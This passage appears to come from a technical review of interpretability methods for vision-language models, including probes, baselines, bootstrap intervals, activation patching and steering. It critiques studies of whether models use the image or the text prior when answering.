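Conditional probing measures only the information that the hidden state adds to the text. If the noun and the picture both indicate that a banana is yellow, the method attributes that information entirely to the noun. The most that any hidden state can add therefore depends on how well the text already predicts the labels in the dataset.

| Yellow images of each typical / atypical object | Left after the noun | Added by a state that contains the exact colour |
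|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 80% / 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 98% / 2% | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 100% / 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The model and its hidden states can be identical in all four rows. Even a VLM that recognises colour perfectly scores zero in the last row, because there are no green bananas and the image therefore adds nothing to the text. A small gain can mean either that the hidden state contains little visual information or that the stimuli left little for it to add. Reporting the uncertainty that remains after the text is known, next to the gain, shows which explanation is possible. A gain of 0.12 bits is nearly all that can be gained if 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain, but only a sixth of it if 0.72 bits remain.

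No statistical adjustment can recover the missing comparison. It requires stimuli in which text and label are independent, such as the rebalanced images in the first row or counterfactual pairs. With such stimuli, the text classifier cannot help predict the label, and subtraction and conditional probing measure nearly the same thing. The difference-in-differences for crossed quads also cancels preferences for particular images.

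A large gain shows that the hidden state contains information about the label that the chosen text features lack, but that information could be about the photograph's background rather than the colour of the fruit.

### Resampling images and questions

A gain of a few points or a tenth of a bit needs a confidence interval, which can come from the *bootstrap*, the resampling method already described for the text classifier. Resampling individual examples would wrongly treat them as independent, because 100 banana images share a noun and a photograph used with several questions appears in several examples.

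Suppose the probe beats the text baseline by 15 points on the 1,000 yellow-object images, and the two give different answers on a quarter of them. Treating the images as independent gives an interval of about 3 points on either side of that gain. If the gain also varies between nouns, with a standard deviation of 10 points, allowing for other nouns widens the interval to about 6 points on either side. Most claims are about new objects and so require the wider interval, because the narrower one covers only new pictures of the same ten objects.

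Psychologists face the same problem when they test many people on a few stimuli. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), cited in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), called it "pervasive but largely ignored" in social psychology.

The resampling should follow the structure of the data.

- If each image belongs to one question, draw questions with replacement, then draw images within each question.
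- If the same images appear with several questions, draw questions and images separately. An example counts as many times as its question was drawn multiplied by the number of times its image was drawn.
- Keep counterfactual pairs and crossed quads whole.
- Compute the probe's score and the baseline's score on the same draw and record the difference. Two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clearly above zero.

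Resampling only the test examples leaves out the variation from training the probe on a particular sample. To include it, the researcher has to retrain both classifiers on each resample and keep all copies of an example on the same side of the train-test split. If copies fall on both sides, a probe can memorise an example in training and then be tested on its copy.

With only ten nouns, even a careful bootstrap is unreliable and tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Adding images of the same ten objects helps little, so it is better to add objects. For the same total number of images, 100 objects with 10 images each support a more general claim than 10 objects with 100 images each.

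## A worked examination: probing for answers that ignore the image

A VLM can answer a question about an X-ray without using the X-ray, and its answer may not reveal this. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect such answers from the model's internal activations. The study includes matched questions and a text baseline, so a reviewer can examine what those controls do and don't rule out.

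### What the labels measure

The model responded to each question twice, once with the image and once without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues compared the two responses to label the one written with the image.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Mirage-like | The two responses give the same answer, and the cosine similarity of their word vectors is above 0.7 |
| Non-mirage-like | The image-free response says that the image is missing or that the model can't answer without it |
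| Ambiguous (discarded) | The image-free response answers as if there were an image, but its answer or wording differs |

The idea comes from Asadi and colleagues, who suggested that a system is not using its images if removing them barely changes its outputs. They were describing the distribution of responses to a type of query, and a single pair of responses is much more likely to match by coincidence. Suppose a model always answers correctly when asked whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, but answers "no" whenever the X-ray is removed. Each time the finding is absent, both answers are "no", and if their wording is similar, the response counts as mirage-like even though the model used the X-ray.

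The opposite error is also possible. A model may decline to answer without an image, yet answer from the question alone once any X-ray is attached. The label is based on how the model behaves without the image, which is only indirect evidence of what it did with the image when it had one.

Ben-Levi and colleagues tried two other labelling schemes. One counted ambiguous responses as mirage-like, and the other used the B-Clean criterion, under which a question is safe if the model can't answer it correctly without the image. Both lowered probe accuracy substantially, so they kept their original scheme. Choosing a label because probes predict it well favours labels that are easy to decode, whether or not they track use of the image.

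### Matched pairs against the text baseline

To build matched pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. If the original and its rephrasings produced at least one mirage-like and one non-mirage-like response, they kept one of each, with the same image. A second, unmatched dataset draws on all the labelled responses but includes at most one per label for each original question.

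The main results cover two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. A third model and a fourth benchmark, MicroVQA, produced too few non-mirage responses. The researchers trained four kinds of probe:

- logistic regression on one layer
- a two-layer neural network on one layer
- logistic regression on all layers joined together
- logistic regression on the difference between the activations with and without the image

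The text baseline is a Naive Bayes classifier. It estimates how often each word and word pair occurs in responses with each label, then combines these frequencies as if they were independent. The table compares it with logistic regression on the model's ordinary hidden states (the residual stream).

| Model and benchmark | Matched: probe | Matched: text | Unmatched: probe | Unmatched: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
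| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 68.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 65.1% | 81.5% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 63.2% | 79.6% |

With unmatched training data, the text baseline beat both the linear probe and the two-layer network in all six cases, with a margin of 7 to 16 points over the linear probe. These results alone give no reason to think that the probes detected more than the wording of the responses.

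With matched training data, the probe won all six comparisons. Only the training data was matched, and the researchers tested these classifiers on unmatched examples too. Both members of a training pair have the same topic and image, so a classifier can't learn that certain topics tend to produce mirages. The text baseline's accuracy fell by 13 to 34 points in five of the six cases. Smaller training sets may explain part of the fall, but the wording of the responses also became more alike. In Qwen's unmatched MedXpertQA data, phrases that refer to the image were 32 percentage points rarer in mirage-like responses than in the others, compared with 4 points in the matched data.

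### How strong the matched result is

The probe's lead is clearest on VQA-RAD, at about 13 points for both models. On MedXpertQA, the lead was 1.3 points for Ovis, whose probe was trained on only nine matched pairs. It was nearly 12 points for Qwen, but partly because the text baseline scored below chance, and the probe itself was only 7 points above 50%. The test sets for the matched condition had at most 100 examples, so a single accuracy measurement is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Ben-Levi and colleagues averaged over repeated splits, which reduces this uncertainty, but the splits share many examples.

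They also say that the matched linear probes beat Naive Bayes for every model, benchmark and type of activation, but their appendix contains an exception. On the outputs of Ovis's feed-forward blocks, the MedXpertQA probe scored 63.3%, below the 66.7% for Naive Bayes.

The reported probe scores also benefit from selection. For the residual stream, the researchers tried averaging activations over three sets of tokens (the response's text tokens, the image tokens plus the response's last special token, or both the image and text tokens) and reported the best result. For attention, they reported the highest test accuracy across all heads and layers. The text baseline had no comparable search. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when models decide to act or abstain, avoids this selection bias with nested cross-validation.

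A larger gap in the controls is that Naive Bayes received only the response, while the probe's activations could also contain information about the question. The two questions in a matched pair mean the same thing but are worded differently, and the wording may have changed the label. For example, a model may be more likely to point out that it has no X-ray when asked "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" than when asked "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" A probe on the response tokens could detect which version the model received, but the baseline could do so only if the response reflected the difference.

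Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the image encoder or the projection module, which don't receive the question. This could mean that the probes rely on question wording, but it could also mean that the signal arises only when the model combines the question with the image.

### Why 98% may be the labelling rule

The probes on differences did far better than the others. On VQA-RAD they reached 97.4% for Ovis and 96.0% for Qwen after matched training, and 98.3% and 95.8% after unmatched training. For each example, the input is

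$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{image}} - h_\ell^{\text{no image}},$$

where each $h_\ell$ is an activation at layer $\ell$ averaged over tokens. To extract activations, the researchers fed the whole conversation back into the model, including its response. The interpretation of $\Delta h_\ell$ depends on which response accompanied the run without the image. Neither the methods nor the appendices specify this. However, Ahmed and colleagues ran the released code and describe the model answering with and without the image before both conversations are encoded. On that description, each activation comes from a different text.

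If so, the difference contains a contribution from wording as well as one from the image. As a simplification, write $t(r)$ for the part of the average activation that depends on response $r$, and $v$ for the effect of the image:

$$\Delta h_\ell \approx t(r^{\text{image}}) - t(r^{\text{no image}}) + v$$

For a mirage-like example, the labelling rule requires the two responses to be nearly the same, so the wording terms almost cancel. For a non-mirage-like example, one response is an answer to the question and the other is a statement that the image is missing, so the wording terms differ greatly. A probe can separate the two labels by measuring this difference, even if $v$ is identical in every example, and it would then have recovered the labelling rule. Neither Ben-Levi and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues raise this objection, which follows from comparing the rule with the probe's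 input.

The appropriate text baseline for this probe would take both responses as input. It would hardly need training, because a search for phrases such as "no image was provided" identifies the non-mirage examples by definition. A score of 98% is therefore not impressive until the researchers remove the difference in wording.

The probes on differences scored lower on the other benchmarks, at 71% to 91% after matched training. Long answers may be the reason. If the model mentions the missing image once and then reasons about the question for several paragraphs, averaging over all the tokens dilutes the mention.

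Ahmed and colleagues also tried a version that removes most of the problem. In both runs, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the response it had written with an image, and they averaged only over the response tokens. The probe had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.897 for the released code. But their data had no paraphrases from which to build the original label, so they instead used a label for whether the image was the right one or was blank or wrong. Their result shows that differences in activations can carry information about the input image when the wording is the same, but not that they can identify a mirage when the image is valid.

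### The Prior Harnessing Index

Ben-Levi and colleagues measure how much the question's text helps a model find the correct answer $a^*$ with the *Prior Harnessing Index* (PHI):

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing)$$

Here $Q$ is the question without its image, and $Q_\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, "What is the answer?" A positive PHI means the question makes the correct answer more likely. The table gives the results for Ovis. The third column assumes natural logarithms.

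| Benchmark | Mean PHI | Typical change in $p(a^*)$ | Correlation of PHI with mirage label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | −0.41 | × 0.66 | −0.36 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1.20 | × 3.3 | −0.23 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.30 | × 1.35 | 0.14 |

Unlike the language prior, PHI uses only the probabilities of the correct answer. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 50% after the empty prompt and 20% after "Is the banana yellow?" If the banana in the picture is green, the correct answer is "no" and PHI is −0.92. The question has moved the model strongly towards the wrong answer. A model with a negative PHI can therefore still have a text-based answer, and the question may have made it more certain.

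The empty prompt also has no answer options. A multiple-choice question can raise the probability of the correct letter just by making letters plausible answers, which may contribute to the higher averages on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. An empty prompt that kept the format and the list of letters would be a better comparison.

### Two kinds of mirage?

Ben-Levi and colleagues use these results to propose that mirages have two causes. In a *textual bias*, the model works out the answer from the text and ignores the image. In a *spurious image*, the text gives too little information for this, so the model forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from it. They expect textual biases on questions with rich text and spurious images on questions with little text, such as those in VQA-RAD. If they are right, removing textual clues from a benchmark could reduce textual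 biases but might leave spurious images.

Matched probes did best on VQA-RAD. The researchers argue that this is because a single cause dominates there, whereas the other benchmarks mix two causes with different directions in activation space. Shorter answers or more consistent question wording in VQA-RAD could also explain the result.

They also used GPT-5-mini to judge whether a person would need the image to answer each question. It judged that 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD needed the image, compared with 58% from MMMU-Pro and 50% from MedXpertQA. But it gave the same judgment for 99% of VQA-RAD's *non-mirage* examples, so the 98% reflects the benchmark more than its mirages. Even when a question needs the image, a model can give the same answer with and without it and never imagine a picture, for example by habitually answering "no" to yes/no questions.

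Mirages might arise differently in questions that need the image than in questions that don't. If so, training a probe on one type should raise accuracy on that type and lower it on the other. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested this with Qwen on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Accuracy was between 58.0% and 61.4% for all four combinations of training and test questions, and probes did no better on the type they were trained on. They conclude that what a person needs the image for differs from what a model needs it for, and turn to PHI as a better measure. The same result would also be expected if there were only one kind of mirage.

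The PHI results only partly support the hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, mirages on MMMU-Pro, where the text helped most on average, should often come from the text and so be more common on questions with a high PHI. But the correlation there is negative, and only 0.13 weaker than on VQA-RAD. That gap could easily be chance if the correlations come from the 144 and 235 unmatched Ovis examples used for probing.

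Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call their labels heuristic and their evidence correlational, say that the Naive Bayes baseline rules out only one class of surface features, and present the two causes as a hypothesis. The abstract of *Mirage Probes*, both in the paper and in its ICML 2026 listing, is less cautious. It says that the text baseline "cannot recover this signal", although Naive Bayes scored well above 50% in several matched comparisons.

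### Tests that would decide the matter

Changing the image instead of removing it would give better labels. A researcher could show the model counterfactual image pairs and label an answer as ignoring the image if it stays the same when the correct answer changes. This would still require repeated runs and images that the model can read, because an answer could also stay the same if the model fails to detect the difference between the images. But the label would no longer depend on whether the model detects that an image is missing.

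The text baseline should use both the question and the response, and the researcher should try several versions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares four text inputs, including word pairs and prompt length, and uses the best one, sequences of three to five characters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds features such as the number of digits and capitalised words, and credits a probe only with its margin over the strongest baseline. Such baselines can perform nearly as well as a probe. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, a classifier using weighted word counts from the responses came within 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC of probes on activations.

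The most demanding baseline would be a probe retrained on the VLM's activations when it is given the same question and response without the image. If the original probe did no better than this baseline, there would be no evidence that it had found anything beyond the text. Testing on held-out matched pairs, and counting how often the mirage-like member gets the higher score, would also remove topic differences from the test.

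None of these tests would show whether the model uses the direction a probe finds. Ben-Levi and colleagues say they can't check this by intervening on the activations, because a mirage is invisible in the output when an image is present. Counterfactual pairs remove that obstacle. If moving the activations along the probe's direction made answers follow the edited pictures more often, and moving them along a random direction by the same amount didn't, the probe's direction would have a causal role. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar intervention. They learned a direction that governs whether a model answers from a counterfactual image or from its prior knowledge, and setting the activations along it gave them better control over which the model followed.

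The spurious-image hypothesis needs a further test. If a model forms an internal picture of an X-ray it never received, its activations should contain visual details that the question doesn't mention, such as which lung is affected, before the model writes them. A probe trained on real X-rays could test for those details in runs without an image. Repeating the test on the VLM's text-only parent, as Singh and colleagues did for drawings described in code, would show whether visual training contributed to these details.

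## When the image is encoded but the answer follows the prior

A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still encode what the image shows in its hidden states but not use it to answer. Several studies have tried to distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses by reading hidden states, altering them and checking whether the answer changes.

### Reading the true count behind a wrong answer

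*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* used 197 counterfactual image pairs from VLMBias, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same number after the edit.

These familiar numbers depended partly on the image, since the questions don't name the animal. Qwen apparently recognised the ostrich in the picture and then gave the usual number of legs for a bird, even though this one had an extra leg.

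To find out whether the hidden states encoded the extra leg, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, at every layer to predict a count of 1 to 9 from the final prompt token. They considered only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out photographs. When the model answered with the familiar count, a probe at some intermediate layer still favoured the true count in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

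The researchers trained the probes only on PixMo-Count, a collection of ordinary images with counted objects, so the probes could not have learned that every edited animal in VLMBias has one extra leg.

The probes could still have reached the true count by mistake, because it is often only one more than the familiar count. If ten layers qualify and each probe independently overcounts by one in 5% of pictures, at least one of the ten would give the "true" count for 40% of pictures, even if the model had not encoded the extra leg. Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors, so the real figure would be lower. Repeating the calculation on the ordinary images would show how often at least one probe predicts three legs for a two-legged bird. The paper doesn't report that rate, so 49.8% and 62.5% are hard to interpret as estimates of how often the model encoded the edit.

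The training labels cause another problem. The researchers trained the probes only on photographs that the model had counted correctly, so the true count and the model's answer were always the same number, and a probe could learn to read either one. In the last layers, where the hidden state encodes the word the model is about to produce, it will probably read the answer. Late probes increasingly favoured the familiar count, but some of that change may come from probes reading the answer rather than from the prior displacing the true count.

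In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied colour in ten VLMs using 493 recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. They trained logistic regression probes on seven of the models. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes already had AUROCs between 0.865 and 1.000. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between images where the model favoured the pictured colour and images where it favoured the usual one. They conclude that the failures come from how a model weighs the picture against its prior, not from poor perception.

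This conclusion is weaker because the paper reports no text-only or blank-image baseline for the probes and is unclear about what they classify. It describes them as classifying the visual attribute, but its limitations section recommends probes trained on specific attribute labels as a more targeted test. The two classes may therefore have been "edited" and "ordinary", in which case a probe can predict the label from traces of the recolouring, though not from the question.

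Another problem is that many of the "failures" were probably correct answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted a success when the pictured colour had a higher logit (the model's score for a word before conversion to a probability) than the usual colour. By this measure, InternVL2 succeeded on 58% of the images, but in a later experiment on 293 of the same 493 images, it was right 83.6% of the time. Having correct answers in both the success and failure groups would make the groups look alike.

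### How activation patching tests for use

*Activation patching* tests whether later layers use the information in a hidden state. For example, we can run the model on an image of a yellow banana, replace one hidden state with the corresponding state from a run on a blue banana, and measure whether the answer "blue" becomes more likely.

1. Run the model on the yellow banana and store its hidden states.
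2. Run it on the blue banana with the same question. At one layer, replace the states at chosen positions with the stored ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of the ordinary run on the blue banana.

If the answer moves from "blue" towards "yellow", the replaced states contained something that affects the answer. The question's wording can't explain the difference, because both runs use the same question. The interpretation depends on which positions had their states replaced.

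| States replaced | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | expected at any layer, since later layers receive only the yellow banana's states | the two runs probably had the same answer anyway |
| Image tokens | later layers still take the colour from the image positions | the text tokens may already hold the colour |
| Text tokens | the colour has reached the text tokens | later layers may fetch it from the image tokens again |
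| Final prompt token | this token holds colour information that the output uses | later layers may fetch the colour from the image tokens again |

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* copied only the final prompt token's state from the edited image's run into the ordinary image's run. It then measured the change in the *margin*, the logit of the true count minus that of the familiar count. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, swaps in layers 4 to 10 had a negligible effect.

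| Where the researchers swapped the state | Average change in margin |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After the attention step of layer 27 | 0.227 |
| After layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

The attention step of layer 27 added 0.160 to the margin (95% interval 0.096 to 0.233), and the feed-forward step that follows it added nothing. Attention is the step that brings in information from other positions, so this is probably where much of the relevant information reaches the final token. The researchers ran these swaps only on the 3-billion-parameter model.

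A swap after the last layer must reproduce the edited image's output exactly, so 0.301 is the edit's entire average effect on the margin. This multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only about 1.35, which is why so few answers changed. About 22% of the effect was present before layer 27 and 74% after it. The experiment shows where the visual effect enters the final token, but not why it is weak.

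The probes and swaps together show why decoding a count from the model's state is not evidence that the model uses it. If the probes are right, the final token's state often contained the true count in the middle layers, yet transferring that state from those layers barely affected the output. The later layers may not use the count in that form. They may also take information from the image tokens again, and in a patched run those tokens still come from the ordinary picture.

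Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the positions matter a lot. They patched states from ordinary images into runs on recoloured ones, using 100 images for each of nine models. They chose the layer based on where the pictured colour overtakes the usual one. The table shows how many answers flipped from the pictured to the usual colour in four of the models.

| Model | All positions | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
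|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2 | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Patching the last token alone flipped at most 1% of answers. At this depth, later layers were still getting most of the colour information from the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, the smaller effect of image-only patching suggests that some of this information had already moved into the text positions. Patching only the text tokens' states had no effect, so the remaining layers could probably still get the colour from the image.

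Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat the flips with all positions patched, and the absence of flips in the other direction, as evidence that these layers determine whether the answer follows the image or the prior. But once every state comes from the yellow banana, the next word has to be the one the model gives for a yellow banana, and this would be true at any layer. All the donor images also showed the usual colour, so a flip towards "yellow" could come from the donor image or from the model's prior. Using a red banana as the donor would separate the two, because an answer of "red" would show that the patch transfers the colour in the picture.

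The last-token results of the two studies are compatible because one study counted flipped answers at a layer partway through the network, while the other measured small changes in logits up to the final layer. At the final layer, patching the last token necessarily transfers the whole answer.

### What fine-tuning the decoder can show

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* also replaced whole layers. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs of ordinary and edited VLMBias images, which raised the model's accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%, and then put layers from the fine-tuned model into the original one. Replacing only the middle layers gave 24.3% accuracy, and the largest gain came when the replaced block grew to cover the final 14 to 20 layers.

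The fine-tuning changed the language model's weights, so the gain suggests that the image encoder's output already distinguished the ordinary pictures from the edited ones. The gain is weaker evidence that the model had learned to count legs, because it could instead have learned a "one more than usual" rule from this training set. The probes could not have learned that rule. If the researchers tested the model on its training images, it could also have memorised them.

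### Steering towards the picture or the prior

*Steering* adds a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing it. If the same vector changes the answer in the intended direction across many examples, the vector affects something the model uses.

Golovanevsky and colleagues built their vectors from pairs of questions about the same image. For a picture of a blue strawberry, they asked a model "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" They subtracted the last text token's state under one question from its state under the other, then averaged the differences over the dataset. Adding this average to the last token's state over several consecutive layers pushed the model towards answering from the picture, and subtracting it pushed the model towards answering from world knowledge.

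| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards prior | Size, towards picture | Size, towards prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Average | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

These are percentages of the inputs that a model originally got wrong, so the score without steering is zero by selection. They also come from the layers where steering worked best.

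The colour result is still good evidence that the models had encoded the image. The vector is the same for every object, so it can't specify that this strawberry is blue and that banana is purple. When steering produces the right unusual colour, the colour must come from the image. The size result is weaker evidence. Each question compares two objects, so a vector that reversed the model's choice would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

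Nooralahzadeh and colleagues made their vectors by subtracting the average state for ordinary images from the average for recoloured ones. They also tried adjusting 100 features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features. Accuracy on 293 held-out images rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. These gains can't be compared directly with the 92.5% figure because the denominators differ. Going by the published accuracies, their vectors corrected between 15% and 33% of each model's errors, but also made up to six correct answers wrong. They report the best of five layers for each model, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

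The two studies disagree about where steering works. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say that steering the last token alone has no effect, so they steered every position, with the best results mostly in early layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues steered only the last token, in middle to late layers, and changed most of the wrong colour answers. This is probably because their vectors do different things. Golovanevsky and colleagues used the difference between "this" and "most", which works like an instruction to look at the image, and the last token can then collect the colour through attention. In support of this, steering LLaVA-Next raised its attention to image tokens far more than changing the question did. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used an average over many recoloured objects, which contains no such instruction and in which the individual colours largely cancel out.

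### Moving an object's location inside the model

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* tested a direction for a specific visual property. The questions asked which quadrant of the picture an object was in, with four lettered options. For each quadrant, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the word that names the object. They then shifted that word's state at position $p$ and layer $\ell$ from its actual quadrant towards another:

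$$h_p^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_p^{(\ell)} + \alpha\,\bigl(C_{\text{target}}^{(\ell)} - C_{\text{source}}^{(\ell)}\bigr)$$

Here $C_{\text{source}}$ and $C_{\text{target}}$ are the averages for the actual and new quadrants, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researchers calculated the averages on different examples from the ones they patched. They measured how often the answer moved to the target quadrant, minus how often it did so with a random vector of the same length.

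When the prompt asked only for a letter, the best layer gave effects of 0.156 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.168 in LLaVA-OneVision and 0.325 in Janus-Pro. An effect of 0.156 means about 16 more answers in every 100 moved to the target than with a random vector. Using the wrong spatial axis, or shifting a word that did not name the object, gave effects within about 0.03 of zero.

The wording of the questions is a possible confound. The objects came from RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, collections of phrases that people wrote to pick out objects in photographs. RefCOCO phrases can include location words such as "left", and some objects, such as the sky, have typical positions. The averages at the object's word could therefore contain spatial information from the text.

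In a blank-image control, the direction's effects fell from about 0.16 to within 0.04 of zero. If the direction worked only through the wording, its effects should have persisted without a picture. This result is stronger evidence of a visual contribution than a probe's score, because it concerns what changes the answer.

However, the control was small, and its result has another possible explanation. The measure detects an effect only when the preferred letter changes. On a blank canvas, a model may favour one default letter so strongly that the same intervention can't change its choice. Measuring the change in the target letter's logit would show whether the direction had stopped working. A mismatched photograph would be another useful control.

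The main results use an intervention strength of $\alpha = 5$, five times the average difference between quadrants. At $\alpha = 1$, which matches that difference, the effects ranged from −0.006 to 0.053 across the ten models. The direction can influence the answer when amplified, but the experiment doesn't show how much the models rely on it in ordinary use. The models may also get the location from other tokens, which the intervention didn't change.

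The effect also depends on the prompt. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the effect was at most 0.006 in eight of the ten models. But the researchers measured the letters' logits at the first output token, where the model is about to start an explanation. In InternVL3-8B, the intervention raised the target letter's logit by 0.421 without changing any choices. When the researchers let three models write out their reasoning and measured again just before the answer letter, the target's logit also rose in all three. The information was therefore not lost, although a zero on the first measure would have suggested it was.

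With the letter-only prompt, steering towards wrong quadrants lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on complete answers from 74.2% to 53.6%. Steering had its largest effect on the first token in Janus-Pro, 0.403 when the model was prompted to describe where it saw the object, but the model's accuracy on complete answers did not fall. A causal effect on the first token may therefore not carry through to the final answer.

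### Where in the network the image starts to matter

Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, compared the last token's hidden state with and without the image. They did this in ten models on six benchmarks. For each layer they computed the cosine distance $d$ between the two states, then compared questions whose answer changed when they removed the image with questions whose answer stayed the same. The distances for the two groups were similar in early layers and separated at what they call the *visual integration point*, $l^*$. They summarise the later layers in a score called *total visual integration*:

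$$\text{TVI} = \frac{1}{L - l^* + 1}\sum_{l=l^*}^{L} d\bigl(z^l_{\text{vis}}, z^l_{\text{blind}}\bigr)$$

The separation is partly a result of the design. The last token's state at the last layer determines the next word, so if two runs give different answers, their states must differ by that layer. The depth at which they begin to differ is the informative result, although Long and colleagues chose $l^*$ by inspecting the curves. The distance between the states also doesn't show that the model read the image correctly, because removing an image shortens the input and may prompt a refusal, and either can change the state regardless of what the image showed.

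On VLind-Bench, TVI had a rank correlation of 0.724 with whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly, compared with 0.087 for attention to the image and 0.298 for the difference between the outputs with and without the image. But VLind-Bench contains pictures that contradict common knowledge, so an answer that differs from the text-only one is more likely to be right. The correlation could be much weaker on ordinary questions, where the prior is often correct. In another test, a method that increases attention to the image raised TVI from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%.

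The studies place the start of visual influence at different depths, but they use different measures.

| Study | Measure | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* | shifting the object's word has its largest effect on the answer | 35–57% |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | the last token starts to favour the pictured colour | 36–71% |
| Long and colleagues | states with and without the image separate | about 60% in Gemma 3 |
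| *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* | changes in the probe's reading start to predict changes in the output | 59–77% |

The last row comes from a regression on the matched pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how far the edit moved the probe towards the true count and how far it moved the model's output. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a probe shift larger by one standard deviation went with an output shift larger by 0.123 logits for layers 12 to 23, and by 0.876 for layers 24 to 35. Rewording the question gave nearly the same result for the later layers, 0.909. The weak coupling in the middle layers is more informative than the strong coupling in the final layers, which is expected in any model because the last token's state produces the output.

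Estimates of depth disagree much less when they come from a single model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, three different tasks and methods gave results within a few layers of each other: shifting the object's word worked best at layer 16, the regression became reliable at about layer 16, and the states with and without the image separated at layers 18 to 20.

The findings are harder to reconcile on the order in which the usual and pictured answers appear across layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked LLaVA-Next what colour most strawberries are while showing it a blue one, and found that the model first favoured the usual colour, then switched to the pictured one in the final layers. With the edited animals, the true count was most readable in the middle layers, and the familiar count dominated later.

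The task may be one reason. The three models in Golovanevsky and colleagues' study named the unusual colour correctly in 82% to 84% of cases when asked about the object in the picture, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-3B got only 6 of the 197 edited counts right. The final layers may simply reflect whichever answer the model is about to give.

The methods of reading the states also differ. Golovanevsky and colleagues, like Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state. It can miss information that a trained probe can find, because the model hasn't yet converted that information into a word. When Long and colleagues passed their states through the logit lens before comparing them, the correlation with correct answers on VLind-Bench fell from above 0.7 to below −0.1. Running both methods on the same colour and counting pairs would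 show whether the order depends on the task or the reading method.
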